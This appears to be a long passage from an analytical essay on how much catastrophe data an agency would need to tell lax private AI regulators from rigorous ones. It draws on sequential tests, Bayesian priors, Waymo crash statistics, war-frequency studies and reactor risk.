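Eight catastrophes under one regulator and none under another give a p-value of 0.0078, which is too high. Nine and none give 0.0039, which is low enough. The agency therefore needs at least nine catastrophes, all under the same regulator, to tell a pair apart. Even if one regulator is lax and the other rigorous, all nine would fall under the lax one only 42% of the time.

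The agency can do better by asking only whether the five regulators are all alike. If they are, and their exposure is equal, each catastrophe after the first has a one in five chance of happening under the same regulator as the first, so the chance that the first three all happen under one regulator is 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%. That result would therefore be significant evidence that the five differ. With four rigorous regulators and one lax one, the first three catastrophes would all happen under the lax one 36% of the time.

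That is a much lower bar, and it suits an agency that only wants to know whether one licensee stands out. It does not help the agency rank the other four. Ranking all five would require the pairwise comparisons, as would a rule that revoked the worst regulator's licence every few years.

### Why a significant result exaggerates

When events are few, only an extreme split can be significant, and an extreme split makes the difference between the regulators look larger than it is. Suppose one regulator is really twice as dangerous as the other. With nine catastrophes, only a split of 8–1 or 9–0 is significant, so if the agency finds a significant difference, it will estimate that one regulator is at least eight times as dangerous as the other. With six, only a 6–0 split is significant, and the estimated ratio is infinite.

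*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two ways a statistically significant result can mislead. A Type S error gets the sign wrong, which here means blaming the better regulator. A Type M error gets the magnitude wrong, and is measured by the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. For normally distributed estimates, exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs when it is below 10%.

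Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people which found that very attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters (p = 0.015). Other research on sex ratios suggested that the true gap was well under 1 point. Gelman and Carlin calculated that even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from a study of that size would be in the wrong direction 19% of the time and would exaggerate the gap eightfold on average.

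When regulators are compared by their counts, an exaggerated difference is a bigger worry than one in the wrong direction. With six catastrophes and a true twofold difference in risk, about one significant result in 65 makes the better regulator look worse. If the true ratio is only 1.5, about 8% of significant results do. Exaggeration is much more likely, and a government might close a regulator because its clients seemed ten times as dangerous as a rival's, when they were really twice as dangerous and replacing the regulator was not worth the disruption.

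Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating these errors from a plausible effect size taken from outside the data. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* disputes how useful this is, arguing that researchers should test against the smallest effect worth caring about, rather than zero, and correct inflated estimates directly. It describes the two error types as useful mainly for teaching and for discussing badly run studies.

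The advice about minimum effects fits licensing well, because no two regulators will ever have exactly equal rates. An agency might decide to act only if one regulator's rate was more than double another's. If the ratio were exactly two, each catastrophe would occur under the worse regulator with probability 2/3. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then need eight catastrophes, all under one regulator, for (2/3)^n to fall below 0.05. Testing for a doubled rate is more useful than testing for any difference, but it takes more evidence, and the estimated ratio would still be exaggerated, because a count of eight to none gives an infinite ratio.

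### What one catastrophe shows

A single catastrophe has a p-value of 1 in the conditional test, since it had to fall on somebody. Yet an agency that believes its regulators are either rigorous or lax learns a good deal from it. Over three years, the likelihood ratio in favour of laxness is

(0.3 × e^(−0.3)) / (0.03 × e^(−0.03)) = 10 × e^(−0.27) = 7.6

Each year without a catastrophe divides the ratio by e^0.09, so it takes ln(7.6)/0.09, or about 23 of those years, to bring the ratio from 7.6 back to 1. If the same catastrophe were the only one in a ten-year record, the ratio would be 4.1.

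The two methods disagree because they start from different assumptions. The conditional test allows for every possible pair of rates, including equal ones. The likelihood ratio assumes the tenfold gap, which accounts for nearly all of its strength. If the lax regulator's rate were 0.02, twice the rigorous one's, one catastrophe in three years would be only 1.9 times as likely under the lax regulator as under the rigorous one.

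If four regulators are rigorous and one is lax, with a catastrophe rate ten times that of each of the others, the first catastrophe still has a two in seven chance (29%) of happening under a rigorous one. An agency that blamed whichever regulator had the first catastrophe would be wrong that often, even if it knew that exactly one was lax and how lax it was. If the lax regulator's rate were only double the others', the agency would be wrong 67% of the time. Whether one catastrophe justifies revoking a licence also depends on how harmful it would be to revoke a rigorous regulator's licence or to let a lax one keep operating.

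Something similar may have happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Enron's collapse in an accounting scandal led to Andersen's criminal prosecution and its end as a major auditor. In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?*, Eisenberg and Macey (2004) studied how often about 1,000 large public companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. After adjusting for client size, region, industry and year, they found no evidence that Andersen's clients did so at a significantly different rate from other large auditors' clients.

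A test that finds no difference does not prove there was none, and corrections to accounts are an imperfect measure of how well an auditor would catch a fraud like Enron's. Still, corrections are common enough to count, and the study covered about a thousand companies. On that evidence, the Enron failure was a poor guide to Arthur Andersen's general standard of work.

### Two clients, two cases

The calculations so far treat every catastrophe as evidence about the regulator, but a catastrophe also depends on the developer that built the model. If each regulator has only a couple of clients, we cannot use the counts to separate the regulator's effect from the developer's.

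Suppose again that ten developers are shared equally among five regulators, but that all five regulators are equally good. Nine of the developers have a catastrophe rate of 0.005 a year whoever oversees them, and the tenth, which is careless, has a rate of 0.095. The regulator with the careless client has a total rate of 0.1, and each of the other four has 0.01. One lax and four rigorous regulators would have the same rates. As long as no developer changes regulator, the agency cannot learn from any number of catastrophes whether the regulator or its client is to blame, because both explanations predict the same counts.

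A model's users are not independent cases for comparing regulators, even if there are hundreds of millions of them, because they all rely on the same safeguards and the same company's decisions. A regulator with two clients supplies about two independent cases, or perhaps only one if both clients share a flawed component.

Two clients per regulator are too few for a comparison, even if the agency knew every developer's true catastrophe rate. If both of regulator A's clients had higher rates than both of regulator B's, the difference could easily be chance. Four developers can be divided equally between A and B in six ways, so chance alone would give A the two worst one time in six, or one time in three if the agency would have found the reverse equally striking. This two-sided probability is 10% with three clients each and 3% (2/70) with four each, the smallest number that brings it below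 5%. Hardly any AI regulator would have four clients if only the largest developers had to hire one.

*Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market mathematically, suggests that there might be many fewer regulators than AI companies, depending on how the market develops. For frontier models, the law may cover too few companies for regulators to be so outnumbered. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a very large frontier developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), these are the developers that must retain an IVO.

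This creates a conflict within Hadfield and Clark's regulatory-market proposal, which calls for enough private regulators in each field for real competition. If ten developers shared two regulators, each regulator would have five clients, and the agency could in principle separate a regulator's influence from its clients'. It could not do so with five regulators, which would have only two clients each. Each added regulator also creates more pairs to compare, with fewer catastrophes in each pair.

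Auditing shows how hard it is to separate a firm's quality from differences in its clients, even when there are many clients. Researchers have long reported that the largest accounting firms do better audits than smaller ones, but the large firms also attract different clients. A 2011 analysis suggested that the gap vanished when researchers compared only similar clients. *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?* tested that conclusion by trying random combinations of the choices that go into such matching, with four common measures of audit quality. Most combinations still showed an advantage for the large firms on most of the measures, so the earlier conclusion was premature.

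Clients that change regulators would provide better evidence. If the careless developer moved and its catastrophes continued under the new regulator, the agency could blame the developer. But the agency would need several catastrophes before and after the move, and a developer that had just caused one would probably change its practices when it changed regulators.

The FRONTIER Act requires rules under which the government must revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified fail to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence if it shows that it reported the problem, that it recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure resulted from the developer's refusal to act rather than the IVO's own work. The decision depends on the IVO's assessment reports, which an agency can examine after a single failure.

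## How long the record must run

To have an 80% chance of telling a lax regulator from a rigorous one, the licensing agency must observe a total of nine catastrophes among their clients. Together, the clients cause 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 catastrophes a year, so the ninth occurs after an average of 9/0.11, or about 82 years. If both rates were ten times higher, the wait would be about eight years.

For any pair of regulators, the average wait is n / (r(1 + R)) years, where r is the better regulator's annual rate, R is the worse one's rate divided by r, and n is the number of events the comparison needs. A tenfold gap needs nine events, a fivefold gap needs 17 and a twofold gap needs 72.

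| Events a year under the better regulator | Tenfold gap | Fivefold gap | Twofold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 82 years | 283 years | 2,400 years |
| 0.1 | 8 years | 28 years | 240 years |
| 1 | 10 months | 3 years | 24 years |
| 10 | 1 month | 3 months | 2.4 years |

The top row is the running example. Connecticut's pilot lasts three and a half years, so it could detect a twofold difference between two IVOs only for harms that happen at least about seven times a year under the better one. The evaluation is due after fifteen months at most, which raises that threshold to about 19 times a year. Some privacy breaches may be that common. Even a ten-year licence would expire with an average of only 1.1 catastrophes on the two regulators' records.

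### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

An agency can review the evidence as it arrives and end the record once there is enough, provided it sets the stopping rule beforehand. Running an ordinary 5% test every year and acting on the first significant result would not work, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for this during the Second World War, when the American military wanted to inspect supplies with fewer tests. The agency keeps a running likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the record is under a lax regulator and under a rigorous one. It declares the regulator lax when the record is at least 19 times as probable under a lax regulator, and rigorous when the reverse is true. The threshold of 19 is 0.95/0.05, for 5% errors in each direction. Any record that leads to a verdict of "lax" is at least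 19 times as probable under a lax regulator as under a rigorous one, so a rigorous regulator receives that verdict at most about one time in twenty.

Taking the logarithm of the ratio gives a score that starts at zero. Each catastrophe adds ln 10 (2.30), and each year subtracts 0.09. The agency stops when the score reaches ln 19 (2.94) or falls to −2.94.

A lax regulator's score rises on average by 0.1 × 2.30 − 0.09 = 0.14 a year. A rigorous regulator's score falls by 0.09 − 0.01 × 2.30 = 0.067 a year. Since 95% of the verdicts are right and 5% are wrong, the average finishing distance from zero in the right direction is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65. Dividing by the yearly movement gives

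- 2.65 / 0.14 = 19 years to identify a lax regulator
- 2.65 / 0.067 = 40 years to clear a rigorous one

Wald's approximation assumes that the score stops exactly on the line. Here a single catastrophe moves the score by 2.30, so it usually jumps well past the line. An exact calculation gives about 25 years for the lax regulator and 42 for the rigorous one. That is faster than a fixed-length test with the same error limits, which would take 63 years, but still much too slow for licensing. If the lax regulator's rate were only double the rigorous one's, Wald's approximation would give about 690 and 860 years, respectively.

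A regulator needs 33 years without a catastrophe before the agency can clear it. One catastrophe is never enough to condemn it, but two within the first 18 years are enough, and 55% of lax regulators would have two in that time. Under this rule, the agency therefore cannot identify a lax regulator until the regulator's clients have caused at least two catastrophes.

Wald's test also assumes that a regulator stays the same throughout. Suppose one does rigorous work for 30 years and then cuts its staff. If its record is clean, its score by then is about −2.7, and it would take three catastrophes to push the score over the upper line.

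Control charts, which factories and hospitals use to detect when a process has gone wrong, handle this better. One kind, the cumulative sum chart, uses the same score but never lets it fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset later failures. With an alarm threshold of 2.94, two catastrophes less than about 18 years apart would trigger the alarm. If a regulator turned lax, the alarm would go off after about 22 years on average. If it stayed rigorous, there would be a false alarm about once in 700 years.

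A simpler chart plots the time between events. If the agency investigated whenever two catastrophes came within five years of each other, it would investigate after 5% of the gaps under a rigorous regulator and 39% under a lax one. This rule is a sensible trigger for an inspection but a weak basis for revoking a licence.

### Driverless cars

These periods are much shorter when the events are common, as road deaths are. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

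| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

At the time, Google's driverless cars had covered about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving them before release.

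Google's project became Waymo, which has since covered the miles by carrying passengers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, analyzed 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. It compared Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched for location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a serious injury or worse. At intersections, its injury crashes with other vehicles were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

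Waymo supplied the mileage for that comparison, and TechSpot notes that the earlier peer-reviewed studies came from the company itself. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, published an outside check, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers removed duplicates and trivial scrapes from the federal crash reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

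Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population.

Later totals are larger but rely more on Waymo's own announcements. Quartz (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles up to March 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) summarises the company's September claim and links to a report that gives the distance as 271 million miles.

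| Severity | What the record supports |
|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes | Clearly fewer overall, including in the IIHS study |
| Crashes with any injury | Clearly fewer: 81% in the IIHS study |
| Serious injury or worse | Significantly fewer, mainly on evidence from Waymo |
| Deaths alone | Too few to say |

The evidence on deaths is thin because, at the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet whose true death rate was 80% lower would need roughly 580 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing any improvement. The national rate is also a doubtful benchmark because it includes fast rural roads that Waymo's cars rarely use. A figure for "serious or fatal" crashes adds little evidence on deaths, because nearly all of those crashes involve serious injuries but no deaths.

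*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo's cars have been involved in so few deaths that counting or excluding this one would substantially change the company's estimated death rate.

The aggregate also combines cities with different results. The IIHS found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its rate was 4% higher.

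Waymo can reach firm conclusions about injuries because it has a human benchmark, which the IIHS drew from 222 billion miles of ordinary driving. A licensing agency has no such benchmark for catastrophes. It would have to compare private regulators with one another, and the catastrophe rate of each would be uncertain.

The agency would also need to know how much activity each regulator oversees. Federal rules require driverless-car companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its mileage, so the IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS). This comparison doesn't require mileage, but it can't show how often each company's cars crash.

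### The peace since 1945

Wars between states are much closer to AI catastrophes in frequency. Only a few large ones have happened since the Second World War, and scholars disagree about whether that shows a real change.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the deadliest quarter. Large wars began once every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, when there were 19, and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003, when there were five.

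In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) tested whether luck could explain the gap. He kept the historical starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the actual sizes, repeating this many times to simulate histories in which the underlying risk never changed. Of these simulated histories, 62% contained a stretch of 64 years or more with no more than five large wars.

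That figure allows for a peaceful stretch starting at any date. If someone had chosen 1940 in advance, the chance of five or fewer large wars would be about 15%, using the Poisson formula with the average rate for the whole period. An agency that notices a quiet spell and then looks for its cause, such as a new chief inspector, has the same problem, because it would also have noticed a quiet spell that began in another year.

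Clauset then extended the simulations into the future, assuming the post-war pattern continued. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset 2018) estimates that the pattern would have to hold for another 100 to 140 years before the peace became statistically significant. The later chapter finds that even with no large wars after 2003, the peace would become significant only a few decades sooner.

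The result depends on what Clauset counted. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the deaths in wars of all sizes instead of concentrating on the largest, and found evidence of a change, most probably around 1950. Clauset told the magazine Nautilus that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten the wait somewhat. He claims only what the sizes and dates of wars can show, and he accepts that the risk may have changed, though not dramatically.

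The number of events is even less favourable for regulators. Clauset had data on 24 large wars over 181 years and still could not confirm that their rate had halved. In the running example, the five regulators' clients would cause about 25 catastrophes in that time, and only if their rates stayed constant.

### Questions that only a larger sample could answer

Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, thought some regulatory questions look scientific but can't be answered by science. In the National Academy of Engineering's *Science and Its Limits* (1986), he traced what he called the regulator's dilemma to science's inability to predict rare events. Regulators have to make decisions about reactors even though, as he pointed out, forecasters could say quite accurately how many people would die in car accidents in 1986 but not how many serious reactor accidents there would be.

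Weinberg's reactor figures show how slowly a clean record builds up evidence. About 1,500 reactor-years had passed since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. He took this to suggest that the chance of a core melt was probably below one in 1,000 a year, and might be below one in 10,000, as engineers' models predicted. By the rule of three, though, 1,500 clean reactor-years exclude only rates above one in 500. Reactors with a rate of one in 1,000 would have produced the same record 22% of the time. Confirming a rate below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean reactor-years, or 75 years for 400 reactors.

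Weinberg's essay also offers a partial solution. Engineers can estimate the risk of a core melt by working out how each component might fail and combining the probabilities. The total may be wrong by a factor of ten, but a comparison of two nearly identical reactors is much more reliable. If one has two backup pumps for its cooling water and the other has one, the engineers need only estimate how much the extra pump reduces the risk.

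An agency could compare two private regulators in the same way if their procedures differed in only one step, such as a second red team. It would have to judge what that step adds, which it could do without waiting for a catastrophe. This comparison would not work for regulators with entirely different methods, and Hadfield and Clark want regulators to be free to choose their own.

### Records that go out of date

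All these waiting times rest on the assumption that the early years of a record still describe the regulator at the end. Kalra and Paddock worried about this even for cars. American road deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a fleet might spend decades showing that it met a standard that was by then out of date.

AI models change much faster than human drivers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated that this length had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a doubling time of about four months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At four months, the length doubles six times in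 two years, so models can then handle tasks 64 times as long.

Suppose only the last two years of a record are evidence of how well a regulator oversees today's models. The likelihood ratio of a clean record in favour of rigour is then e^(0.09 × 2), or 1.2, far below the 19 that the sequential test requires. The ratio can't rise further because each new year replaces an old one, so a regulator with 20 clean years has no more evidence in its favour than one with two.

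The two-year window hardly helps to catch lax regulators either. One catastrophe in that time gives a ratio of 8.4 in favour of laxness, short of the 19 needed. Two would be more than enough, but the chance that a lax regulator has two or more in two years is below 2%.

A sharp cut-off at two years is crude, but a gradual one gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the risk doubles every year as models become more capable, the lax regulator's rate has now reached 0.1 catastrophes a year, and the rigorous regulator's rate has always been a tenth of that of the lax one. The lax regulator's expected past catastrophes then add up to 0.1 / ln 2 = 0.14, however long it has been operating. It would have a clean record 87% of the time, against 98.6% for the rigorous regulator, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.14.

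Longer tasks don't translate directly into greater risk, and a regulator may change less than the models it examines. If it resisted pressure from a client five years ago, that is still some evidence of its independence. But a clean record would be weak evidence even if old years lost relevance more slowly. If a year of evidence lost half its weight every five years, the record would be worth at most 7.2 fresh years, however long it ran, and its likelihood ratio would stay below 2.

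The peace Clauset studied could become statistically significant if it lasted another century, but waiting would therefore not do the same for an AI regulator's record, because old evidence stops applying about as fast as new evidence arrives. A regulator with a bad record could also dismiss a catastrophe by arguing that it involved models nobody sells any more.

### Billions of queries

Developers might object that regulator-years are the wrong unit. People send AI systems billions of queries, and if none has led to a catastrophe, that seems like far more experience than any number of years could provide.

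If a regulator's clients answer a billion queries a day, they answer 365 billion a year. After one year without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the chance of a catastrophe below about one in 120 billion per query. That chance is small, but the clients will answer another 365 billion queries next year, so the limit for that year is three catastrophes. The agency gets the same limit from one regulator-year. If traffic grew tenfold, the limit for the next year would be 30.

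More traffic produces evidence faster if each query has the same small, independent chance of causing a catastrophe. With ten times the traffic, the agency would see ten years' worth of exposure in one year, but it would also expect ten times as many catastrophes. Waymo's miles work this way, and they are informative because its cars have many minor crashes and each mile is a fairly separate chance of having one.

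Queries to the same model are much less independent, since an attack that gets past its safeguards once will probably work a million times. A billion harmless answers from one version provide little evidence about flaws that no one has tried to exploit, and the next version may have new ones. If we count versions instead of queries, a regulator whose clients have released 20 versions without a catastrophe has 20 cases, and the 95% upper limit on the chance that a version leads to a catastrophe is about 14%.

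Many catastrophes could not come from a single query. Making a biological weapon would take months of work, materials and a laboratory as well as answers from a model, so that risk depends on how many people have the intention and the means to try. If there were ten such groups in the world, the record would contain at most ten trials a year, even if billions of people used models for recipes or homework. An AI agent that carried out a cyberattack by itself would also do so over a long series of actions, and the relevant exposure would be the number of times that agents had the opportunity.

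A growing denominator can also make a regulator look better even if it does nothing differently. Clauset warns that dividing war deaths by world population nearly always produces a decline, because population has grown so much. If a regulator's clients handled ten times as many queries but still caused one catastrophe every ten years, the rate per query would fall by 90%.

The choice of denominator matters for ordinary incidents too. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported self-driving car incidents with 23.4 million autonomous miles driven in California over four years. Incidents rose slightly while incidents per million miles fell, but neither trend was statistically significant. The incidents came from several jurisdictions but the miles came only from California, so even the average rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles is uncertain.

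Queries are a reasonable unit for harms that one answer can cause to one person, such as a wrong dose of a medicine. Because millions of people ask about medicines and mostly act separately, a regulator whose clients' models gave dangerous advice twice as often as a rival's could stand out within months.

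## Bayesian estimates and the weight of the prior

A licence may come up for renewal after three years, long before the regulator's record alone can support a conclusion. Bayesian methods let the agency combine the record with whatever else it knows. Before looking at the record, the agency states how probable it thinks each catastrophe rate is (the prior). Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the record to give the probabilities the agency should hold afterwards (the posterior).

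Suppose the agency thinks a regulator is equally likely to be rigorous or lax, so the odds are even. Bayes' theorem multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of the record, which for a clean record is e^(0.09T) in favour of rigour. After T clean years, the probability that the regulator is lax is

1 / (1 + e^(0.09T))

The estimate falls from 50% to 47% after 18 clean months, 43% after three years and 29% after ten. An agency that began at 20% would reach 18%, 16% and 9%. After three clean years, the two agencies' estimates would still be 27 points apart, compared with 30 at the start.

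### The gamma-Poisson formula

A real regulator's rate could take any value, not just 0.01 or 0.1. The usual prior for a Poisson rate is a gamma distribution, the same family of curves that described changing conditions when catastrophes cluster. A Gamma(a, b) prior has a density proportional to r^(a−1) e^(−br) and a mean of a/b. The probability of x catastrophes in T years is proportional to r^x e^(−rT). Multiplying the two gives

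r^(a+x−1) e^(−(b+T)r)

which is another gamma distribution, with a + x in place of a and b + T in place of b. The posterior mean is therefore

(a + x) / (b + T)

The prior acts like an earlier record of *a* catastrophes in *b* regulator-years, and the agency adds the actual record to it. The table gives the estimated rate under three priors that different people might reasonably propose.

| Prior | 18 clean months | 10 clean years | 100 clean years | One catastrophe in 3 years |
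|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(0.5, 0) | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Gamma(1, 10) | 0.087 | 0.05 | 0.0091 | 0.15 |
| Gamma(1, 100) | 0.0099 | 0.0091 | 0.005 | 0.019 |

After 18 clean months, the highest estimate is 34 times the lowest. The agency would expect this regulator's clients to cause a catastrophe every three years under the first prior and about every 100 years under the last.

The estimates differ this much because eighteen clean months are compatible with a very wide range of rates, not because the formula is flawed. Any method that produced a single confident figure from those months would have to rely on other information. The rule of three can also be read as having a prior, since Gamma(1, 0), which treats all rates as equally likely, gives exactly the same 95% limit of 3/T. The estimates from the three priors converge as evidence accumulates, and after 100 clean years they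 differ less than twofold.

The spread shows that the agency cannot present such a posterior as a finding about the regulator. Under a Gamma(1, 100) prior, the estimate was 0.0100 before the regulator started work and 0.0099 after 18 months without a catastrophe.

### No neutral starting point

An agency that uses a "noninformative" prior, meant to add no information of its own, must still choose among several, and their results differ most when there are no events. One standard choice has a density proportional to 1/r. The statistics blog Publishable Stuff (2014) notes that after a count of zero this prior yields an improper posterior, one whose probabilities do not add up to a finite total. The blog prefers the Jeffreys prior, the Gamma(0.5, 0) in the table, which can handle zeros. With no events, its 95% upper limit is 1.9/T, well below the rule of three's 3/T.

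Kerman notes in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* that the effect of noninformative priors is most conspicuous, and potentially controversial, for rare events. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new medical dye that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The 95% upper limit on the risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8% depending on which noninformative prior they used, and they concluded that nobody could call such an analysis objective.

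Noninformative priors can also imply things that nobody believes. After 18 clean months, an agency using the Jeffreys prior would expect 1.7 catastrophes a year from its five regulators together. One of Winkler's co-authors had a personal reason to prefer a prior based on actual knowledge. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When he and his colleagues used the rule of three's limit as the test's false-positive rate, they got about a 2% chance that she had the disorder. A prior that drew on medical experts' advice gave 5%, so the supposedly cautious limit had understated the danger to her.

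### Where a prior could come from

Published estimates of AI catastrophe are an obvious source for the prior. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, in which the experts rated risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if nobody added new safeguards. They put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of 24 risks, and for five risks it still exceeded 10% after "pragmatic mitigations".

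The agency would convert 21.5% over five years into a yearly rate of −ln(0.785)/5 = 0.048. Dividing this among five regulators gives about 0.01 each, which matches the rigorous rate in the running example only by coincidence. The survey's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times the FRONTIER Act's, so the same experts would presumably expect events above the Act's threshold much more often. But the survey also counts harms such as the collapse of democratic norms, which no private regulator would have on its record. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

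Other estimates vary far more. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so an agency could triple its prior by choosing the mean. When the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question, the median was about 50%, but the audience was not a random sample. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from 10–20% by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define "doom" differently. None of these figures estimates the rate under a particular regulator, and many don't specify a time period.

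A 2022 forecasting tournament about threats to humanity gives some evidence of how well such people forecast. The participants were 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that have since been resolved. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Individual forecasters did no better overall than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts.

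The institute found no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so the agency can't use the results to decide whose catastrophe estimate to trust. Accuracy on unlikely events is also very hard to measure. If all 38 questions had been about unlikely events and none had happened, that outcome would be only 1.4 times as probable under a constant forecast of 0.1% as under one of 1%.

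Engineers would estimate the rate from its parts. For a biological attack, they might estimate how many groups try each year, how often a model's safeguards fail, how much the model's help matters and how often the attempt then succeeds. If each of the four estimates is accurate to within a factor of three, and their errors are independent, the product is accurate only to within a factor of about nine, close to the factor of ten that Weinberg allowed for reactors. But a regulator can dispute each step separately, and red-teaming can measure how often the safeguards fail.

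Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, think the forecasts of a reliability growth model could supply a prior. However, they note that researchers have rarely checked whether forecasts made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time, and a prior about rare failures needs that level of confidence.

The agency could also use records from another industry, giving them less than full weight. Suppose regulators of a comparable hazard had two catastrophes in 400 regulator-years. If the prior consisted only of that record at full weight, an AI regulator's estimated rate would be 2/403, or 0.005 a year, after three years without a catastrophe, and 3/403, or 0.0074, after three years with one. If the agency judged the other industry a poor guide and counted its record at a tenth, as 0.2 catastrophes in 40 years, the estimates would be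 0.2/43, or about 0.005, and 1.2/43, or 0.028. The lower weight therefore barely changes the estimate after three years without a catastrophe, but nearly quadruples it after three years with one.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An agency may be unable to defend a complete prior but able to defend one statement about it, such as "we are 90% confident that this regulator's rate is no higher than 0.01". Infinitely many priors fit that statement. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) for such cases. CBI uses the least favourable conclusion that any of those priors leads to.

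Zhao and colleagues applied conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to Kalra and Paddock's question of how far driverless cars must travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers, whose rate is p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths a mile. Suppose a company aims for a rate 100 times lower, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and evidence from before road testing justifies 90% confidence that it has succeeded. For example, the cars might have a simple backup system that engineers can check thoroughly.

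The least favourable prior then has only two possible rates. It puts the whole 90% at ε, the highest rate that meets the target. It puts the remaining 10% just above p, because a car there is too dangerous but still has the best chance among such cars of a clean record. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver are

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((p − ε)n)

With 90% prior confidence, reaching 95% means raising the odds from 9 to 19, which takes n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε), or 69 million miles. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million lies between the two, but their 95% comes from the rule of three and is not the probability that the claim is true. Under CBI, no number of clean miles can support a claim that the car is safer than ε, because the company made no prior claim about rates below ε.

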